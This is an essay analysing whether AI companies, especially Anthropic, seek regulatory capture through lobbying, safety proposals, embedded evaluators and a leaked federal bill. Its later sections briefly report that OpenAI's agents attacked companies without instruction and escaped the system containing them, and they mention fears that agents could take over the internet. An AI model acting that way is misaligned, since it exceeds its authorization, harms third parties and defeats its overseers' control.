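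Critics call AI companies' warnings about their own technology "doom marketing". In June 2026, days after filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the suggestion depended on other developers around the world agreeing and on somebody enforcing the agreement. With those conditions, the suggestion committed Anthropic to little. Even so, a company about to sell shares had little obvious reason to tell investors that its main product should improve more slowly.

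Nicolas Kayser-Bril works at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions. His *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives do something new by talking about enormous future harms so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem small. In his view, this lets them claim that only they know how to control their creations.

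Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement on extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that they noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

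Parts of this history do not fit the charge well. Kayser-Bril treats the pause letter of March 2023 as a sign of bad faith because none of the executives who signed it paused, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it. The AI Act that negotiators agreed in December 2023 imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 draft had not done. If companies warned of extinction to keep binding rules away from their most powerful models, they failed in Europe.

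### How Clark, Amodei and Hoffman answered

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. He said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared the law's disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine. Clark also argued that light rules now could prevent harsher ones after an accident, like those he thought had been imposed on nuclear power.

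Amodei (2025) replied at greater length a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". He also said Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

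Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as others trying to deploy AI responsibly. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Their exchange was about character and party loyalty and left open whether SB 53 would hurt startups.

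The journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei were "not faking it" in substance, and that they and Sacks really disagreed about the technology. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator who fears catastrophe from AI. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried, but thought the company was hypocritical because it benefited from presenting safety as a problem it could solve.

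In August 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the cost of computing. The two-firm example partly supports him, because exempting the smaller company reduced the leader's profit. But Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, Google and other companies too large for the exemption. It could gain an advantage over them if it already does most of what a law requires, though nobody outside the companies knows what compliance costs each of them.

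### What the companies did, 2023 to August 2026

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke licences. He said the rules should not slow down startups or open-source projects. A week later he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. In June *Time* reported that OpenAI had been lobbying since 2022 to weaken the Act, chiefly by arguing that regulators should not treat general-purpose systems like GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

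Altman had changed his position on licensing by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a plan for outside evaluation, but the evaluator could not stop a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

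OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic, which critics accuse of wanting strict rules, asked legislators to soften the bill, partly by removing the state's power to sue a company over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not quite endorse it.

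Amodei later explained his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He wrote that Anthropic's own safety policy had shown how easily a fixed list of requirements goes wrong. Staff could end up spending 95% of their compliance effort on things that barely mattered while missing larger risks. Changing a law is harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

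The companies divided more clearly in 2025 over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta supported the ban. Anthropic publicly opposed it before the Senate removed it. When preemption came up again in June 2026, the *Miami Herald* reported in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that Anthropic had asked Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal law.

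Anthropic made its most demanding proposal that same month. Amodei wanted outside experts to test powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would rise with a company's global revenue and repeated violations.

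| Company | What its leaders said publicly | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman warned of extinction and asked for licensing in 2023, then rejected release approval in 2025 | Lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; asked for relief from state laws; accepted SB 53 after it passed |
| Anthropic | Amodei warned of extinction in 2023; asked for power to block releases in June 2026 | Sought a softer SB 1047, then gave it cautious approval; fought the ban on state laws; supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 |
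| Google | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, signed the extinction statement | Lobbied to loosen the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; asked for federal preemption |
| Microsoft | Proposed licensing highly capable models in May 2023 | Lobbied to loosen the EU AI Act; reportedly supported the ban on state laws |
| Meta | Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of extinction | Opposed SB 1047; reportedly supported the ban on state laws; refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI |
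| xAI | Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter | Musk supported SB 1047, then sided with Sacks against Hoffman in 2025 |

Most large companies fought the binding rules that legislators proposed. If Altman's request for licensing was a plan to shut out rivals, he abandoned it before it produced anything. His record better fits the charge from the left, that OpenAI could look responsible by asking for a federal agency that was a distant prospect while opposing laws that were close to passing. OpenAI may instead have changed its mind once competition with China became the main subject in Washington.

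*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that the wider technology industry has seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and that large companies have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. This concession is telling because the paper argues against a central AI regulator, and examples of companies capturing one would have strengthened its case.

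Anthropic is the exception, and the federal government has not rewarded it. In July 2025 the Department of War awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, but on 27 February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the designation among the dangers of military AI. The administration also temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model in June.

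This hostility is weaker evidence of good faith than it may seem. The February dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not about its support for safety laws. The company's quarrels with the administration also did not ruin it commercially. Amodei wrote in January that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold during a year in which it criticised government policy, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. Still, a company trying to capture a regulator would usually avoid offending the government that would appoint that regulator.

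### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts about how AI companies were influencing American regulation. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before any American state had a law on frontier AI. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and foundations in the United States and Europe. None of them worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

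| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding university research | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding details about models | 9 |
| Status: officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
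| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting can work through warnings or reassurance, but the experts gave more examples of reassurance. Companies told officials that regulation would help China win an "arms race", or offered their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. One former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details, where legislators were bound to lose.

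Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. One thought companies had no reason to build regulatory barriers yet, because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI now sell tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI a year. Another thought that rules could add little to the barrier that billion-dollar training runs already created.

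The former staffer gave a more lasting version of Sacks's argument, which was that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law because this would add little to their own costs while forcing competitors to reach the same level. Other experts thought some companies sincerely wanted to protect the public. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

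The counts reflect what experts believed about influence, not the actual effect of each channel. Wei and colleagues also showed the experts a list of possible channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues define capture to include weak as well as excessive regulation, and they doubted the sincerity of some companies that accused others of capture. The same caution applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in companies that safety rules might affect.

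A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), found similar evidence. It examined 100 articles published around the final EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and found 249 cases that matched one of 27 patterns of corporate influence. The most common involved claims that regulation stifles innovation, and companies breaking or stretching existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Because the study looked for patterns in published articles, it could count tactics but not establish which ones had changed a law.

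### Open-weight models and the small-firm exemption

Critics have a better argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered restrictions. On 24 July companies published a letter urging Washington not to limit open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

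Amodei answered that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But a testing rule could restrict open-weight models without mentioning them. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once a company publishes the weights, other people can remove the safety training and nobody can recall the copies, so a model that passes a test behind filters might fail it without them.

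The government could also reverse the release of a closed model but not of an open one, so regulators would have to be surer that an open model is safe before allowing its release. This heavier burden on open-weight developers has a safety reason, but it also protects companies like Anthropic that sell access to closed models. Anyone judging whether the rule reflects regulatory capture would have to decide how much of the extra burden the extra danger justifies.

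Amodei's June proposal also requires developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft. This duty would not restrict open-weight releases if it ended when a company chose to publish, but it would amount to a ban on them if it continued. The July bill that the U.S. House of Representatives printed avoids this problem by treating only unauthorized access to weights as a safety incident. But it counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it, so publishing weights would trigger the same reporting duties as a commercial launch.

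Exempting small companies answers only part of this objection. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A university or young startup could publish a model without testing, but a company the size of Nvidia or Alibaba could not. Small companies rarely have the money to train models that rival the best closed ones.

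Most startups use other companies' models instead of training their own, so an exemption for developers does not protect them as buyers. Suppose a startup spends $1 million a year running an open-weight model and would have to pay $3 million for a similar closed one. If a safety rule keeps the open model off the market, the startup pays $2 million more a year, even though it has nothing to comply with, and a closed developer gains a customer. This is closer to Stigler's example of butter producers who want the state to suppress margarine than to his examples of licensing.

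Export controls on AI chips have a more direct effect on competitors. Amodei wants the United States and its allies to tighten them, and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. He gives national security as the reason, and Anthropic argued in July that authoritarian governments could use dangerous models whether or not anyone published the weights. OpenAI and Google would benefit from the same controls. Companies that signed the letter have interests too. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

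### Standing in the middle

A company might also gain by appearing more reasonable than the people on either side of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticises "doomerism", by which he means both believing that catastrophe is inevitable and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also calls it absurd to say there is nothing to worry about, a view he attributes to many American policymakers. He asks for limited rules while people learn whether the evidence justifies stronger ones.

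According to theories of radical flanks, this is a good position for a moderate group. A legislator who has heard PauseAI call for a global halt may find a transparency law mild. If that legislator has also heard Sacks dismiss regulation, Anthropic may seem like a sensible source of advice. Amodei publicly distances himself from the most alarming voices, and Simpson and colleagues thought such distancing could help moderates benefit from a contrast with radicals. But no one has tested whether a company gains in the same way.

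Amodei thinks the radicals had a negative flank effect. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", demanded extreme action without enough evidence and made a backlash inevitable. Other events could explain the backlash equally well, including Trump's election, the companies' lobbying and fear of falling behind China. After the backlash had begun, legislators still enacted several of the laws he wanted.

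A person who sincerely thinks the risk is serious but uncertain would also take a middle position, so the position is weak evidence of motive. Amodei says Anthropic gave the same cautious advice when warnings were popular and when they were not. But he went from asking for disclosure in 2025 to asking for government control over releases in June 2026. He attributes the change to evidence that models had become dangerous, particularly Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious weaknesses in software. Public anger at AI companies was also growing, so a company that followed public opinion would have moved in the same direction.

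Anthropic's early support for SB 53 and its opposition to the ban on state laws are better evidence of conviction, because most of the industry and the White House opposed both positions at the time. Its call for government power to block model releases is harder to judge. The power would apply to Anthropic's own models, and the company promised substantial money to promote the idea. But Congress was unlikely to grant the power quickly, and a delay that affected every large developer equally would keep the leading companies ahead.

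The middle position draws suspicion from both sides. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the obvious response to a company that warns of catastrophe: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Shapira argues that Anthropic makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation for caution benefits the whole industry, including companies that oppose every safety law.

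In January, Amodei answered that stopping is "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and authoritarian governments would continue even if every democracy stopped. That belief also justifies Anthropic's business. By June, the company was willing to discuss a slowdown if other developers accepted it and it could be enforced, so its case for continuing to build now depends partly on how hard it works to bring about such an agreement.

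## What the companies proposed in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the whole AI industry to slow down. In October *Politico* obtained a federal AI bill that Anthropic's staff had been showing privately to congressional offices. Safety advocates attacked the bill as weaker than one already before Congress. Critics saw commercial interest in both the essay and the bill.

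### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 had made little sense. Models were then so weak, he argued, that studying them for safety would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. The other reason was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

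His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
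3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

The second step is legally risky because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals discuss safety. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei asked governments only to permit the talks, not to join them. The European Union could not easily grant the same permission because it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

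Altman replied within a day that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

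### Who would gain from an agreed slowdown

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*, described in Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. They want a court order ending the agreement and three times the damages they can prove.

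The plaintiffs built their case from public statements. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the law might forbid their plan, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign that the companies went ahead anyway. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to prove that the companies agreed to slow down at all, since promising to admit evaluators is different from agreeing on a rate of progress. Lehane's remark helps them most, because it shows that the companies were working together before the essay appeared.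 They would also have to show that the agreement harmed customers.

Companies that lobby together face much less antitrust risk. In a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws restricting truckers, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly asking the government for rules. If AI companies persuaded Congress to limit the speed of AI progress, a cartel case against the limit would probably fail, and critics would have to argue instead that the companies had captured the legislators.

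Critics on the left and the right both object to letting the leading companies set the industry's limits. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argues from the left in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but "not worried enough to delay going public". From the right, David Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Karpf wants the government to regulate the companies more aggressively, while Sacks wants fewer rules.

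An example with invented numbers shows how an agreed slowdown could protect a leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a challenger, measured at the leader's current pace, and the challenger is progressing one and a half times as fast. The challenger reaches the leader's present level in four months and overtakes it after a year. If both agree to slow to half the leader's current pace, the challenger needs a year to reach the leader's present level and never overtakes it. Both companies might also save some of the money they now spend trying to outdo each other.

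If the leader is pulling away, a limit on both companies would instead protect the challenger. For example, if the leader makes two months' progress each month while the challenger still makes one and a half, the gap keeps growing without a limit. Anthropic may be in the leader's position. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. If Anthropic's rivals have not sped up as much, Anthropic would give up more than they would under a limit.

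The type of limit also affects which companies benefit. According to The Next Web, on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies could pass only by showing adequate safeguards. Such limits would hold back the leading company first and let others catch up. In his essay, Amodei instead proposed limits on the rate of progress, which would tend to preserve each company's position.

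Amodei argued that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A critic could read this as an admission that the plan protects the leaders, but an agreement that makes everyone safer may require that protection, because a company is more likely to accept a slowdown if it keeps its place.

Companies in a cartel are tempted to cheat, because a member that breaks the agreement gains at the others' expense. Evaluators inside every laboratory could catch a company that secretly trained faster than it had promised. This would help safety, but it would also make an anticompetitive agreement easier to keep. A law could separate the two uses by requiring the evaluators to report to the government and having the government set the limit on training speed, so that the companies would not decide how much competition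 to give up.

Some safety advocates think Amodei's slowdown would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Amodei's sequel essay of 30 November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China refused a deal, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

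Lifland could welcome an agreement among American companies as a first step even if it made them richer. He would also have reason to worry about a company that benefits from a short slowdown and opposes a long one. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

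### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's own reports whether the company is keeping its promises. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei's remedy was to let evaluators in, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work at the company. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

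Amodei compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf objects that banks admit supervisors only because the law makes them, and that supervisors can threaten banks with heavy fines. He also worries about pay, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that an evaluator who earned that much would probably be paid with money from people with a stake in Anthropic, and that one who earned a fifth of it would eventually apply for a job there. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

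The Enron comparison supports Karpf's worry about money more than his worry about voluntary arrangements. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose and paid the firm, and the firm failed. After the scandal, Congress created a board to register, inspect and discipline auditors, though companies still pay for their own audits. A legal duty to hire an AI evaluator is probably not enough unless somebody also checks the evaluators.

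SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a more detailed case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which Karpf cites. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

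Gyges's argument about METR's funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would go to METR, but admits that this can't be proved.

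In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It had also brought in SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face, one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had attacked. METR would publish its results. The rules on independence answer some of Karpf's points about money, but not his objection that Anthropic can withdraw its cooperation.

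METR's first assessment after moving in offers some evidence for both sides. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator that Anthropic fully controlled would be unlikely to publish this criticism.

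Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real safety reason, because the information might speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow, but withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead. Readers cannot tell how much each reason mattered to a given redaction. A government body with the legal right to see the full version could judge this without giving competitors the information.

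### The leaked bill

On 16 October, *Politico* reported on a confidential draft bill that Anthropic representatives had pitched to members of Congress. Most critics compared it with July's FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker, though better in a few places. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms that *Politico* described.

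| Question | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm counts? | Close to California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, for harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls |
| Who certifies evaluators? | A Commerce Department official licenses those who check the largest companies | Evaluators register with the department and certify themselves |
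| Who can block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, by order | A federal court, if the department asks it to |
| What does the court do? | No approval needed before an order | Decides every question afresh and weighs the harm of blocking the model |
| Can officials set standards later? | Evaluators must meet licensing standards | No power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
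| What happens to state laws? | Overrides state laws on catastrophic risk; keeps those protecting children | Does the same, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Company security, escapes and automated research | Weaker provisions | Stronger provisions |

Both bills use the same figures for harm, so these cannot explain why critics preferred the FRONTIER Act. Both also require the danger to be imminent before anyone can block a model. Amodei had built much of his case for slowing down on the OpenAI incident, in which nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. To use either bill after a similar incident, an official would have to show that the same model might soon do far worse.

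The bills differ more on evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an AI law institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits, since nobody would license them or set standards for their work. The draft's requirements for evaluators were also weaker than those Anthropic had said a day earlier that it applied to its own. An evaluator that got all its income from one developer might still be able to register, though it could hardly be financially independent of that developer.

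The two bills would also handle an emergency very differently. Suppose an evaluator found that a model already on sale could soon help someone release a deadly virus. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, without relying on what the evaluator had said. The court would owe no deference to either, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public. Unless the company withdrew the model itself, people could presumably keep using it until the court ruled. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model by provisional order before any court ruling.

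Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth advocacy group, pointed out that Anthropic's draft would not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He also thought its ban on state action would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model. If he is right, the draft would have left the public with less protection in an emergency than no new law would.

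The lack of power to set standards would matter more over time. As models changed, only Congress could tighten the rules, because officials had no authority to do so and states could no longer pass stricter laws in the areas the bill covered. Amodei himself had warned in June against fixed lists of safety requirements. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

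Hashim says the draft has good provisions on how companies secure their systems and handles two risks better than the FRONTIER Act does: a model escaping the system that contains it, as OpenAI's agents did, and AI that automates its own development. But he thinks these gains matter less than what the draft would give up.

### Anthropic's defence and the promised revision

Anthropic at first defended the draft bill. A spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft represented proposals the company had been promoting since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By 19 October, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, had answered the critics on X. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length.

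Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's June proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with only a few of them. The draft left out Amodei's ideas about pacing because they were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow. The draft preserved state rules on child safety, whistleblowers and common-law liability, and Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also said some members of Congress would not vote for a federal law without limits on the states. This gave Anthropic a political reason to include limits, but it does not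 explain why the draft went further than the FRONTIER Act.

Cimino defended the judge's role more firmly. Officials can already go to court quickly over urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, and Cimino wanted AI to work similarly. Cimino thought the power to stop a model was large enough that someone might abuse it, but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. Cimino also said Anthropic had copied its figures for harm from California's law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

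Mowshowitz replied that the workplace comparison counted against the draft. American safety law lets the Labor Department get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. Losing control of an advanced AI might also be irreversible, whereas ordinary workplace accidents do limited damage. He wanted officials to be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards.

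Anthropic had good reason to fear abuse, because the administration had already designated it a supply-chain risk. Hashim thought the bill came from a company focused on protecting itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz agreed that officials might abuse the power, but thought Anthropic was putting its business first. Letting officials act at once but making them justify the order to a judge within a few days would address both fears. A company that rejected even that would look as if it mainly wanted to avoid being stopped.

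Amodei gave a different account of the draft on 7 December. EconoTimes reported that he described it as less than a formal bill, and said that he had not read it and that his team had gone beyond what it was supposed to do. He also said the language on state laws was too broad but that Anthropic's position had not changed. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. Either the company endorsed text its chief executive had not read, or it changed its view of the text after the criticism.

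### Did a flank pull Anthropic back?

Anthropic seems to have changed course because people on its own side criticized it. Cimino answered them point by point within days and promised to revise the language on state laws. The evidence that safety advocates influenced policy is stronger here than for most of the state and federal laws.

However, this was not a radical flank effect in the usual sense. Most of these critics were hardly radicals. Encode and AVERI work through lobbying and policy analysis, and they preferred a bill that members of both parties had introduced. A radical flank effect also works through outsiders, whereas these critics pressured Anthropic directly.

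Anthropic may have been unusually vulnerable to this pressure. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company benefits from its reputation for safety. He said many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Customers and journalists, he said, sometimes respond similarly. A company that recruits this way has a lot to lose when safety advocates call its bill dangerous. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the company was on the defensive. But there is no public record of staff or recruits objecting to the bill, so this explanation is a guess.

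Without the leak, Anthropic's draft might have weakened other groups' position. Mowshowitz worried that legislators would treat it as a starting point for negotiation. If the company with the strongest reputation for caution asks for a judge's approval before anyone can block a model, a legislator may conclude that a moderate proposal like the FRONTIER Act is extreme.

Cimino promised changes on state laws and was open to new figures for harm, but offered only further discussion of the judge's role. By 30 November Amodei was proposing legislation that included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. This proposal went well beyond the leaked draft. But the ideas about evaluators and pacing cannot have come from the October criticism, because Amodei had proposed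 both in September.

### Testing both documents for capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture turns on the public interest, a shift in policy and the industry's part in causing it.

Amodei's September essay does not meet the standard for capture, because no policy has shifted. Congress has granted no antitrust waiver and set no speed limit. The essay was also public, so critics could examine what it asked for, unlike the private lobbying that makes capture hard to detect. The accusation in *Buist*, that competitors made an agreement among themselves, fits the essay better. A future waiver could raise the question of capture if it let companies discuss much more than safety, such as prices or release dates. Legislators could guard against this by having a government official attend the talks and publish a record of them.

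The leaked draft comes closer to meeting the standard. The public interest is fairly clear, since most people would want the government to be able to stop a model that was about to kill many people. Critics can point to specific clauses that would make this harder, and can compare them with another bill and with Anthropic's own June proposals. In those proposals, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block an unsafe model much as aviation regulators ground aircraft, which they can do without first getting a judge's permission.

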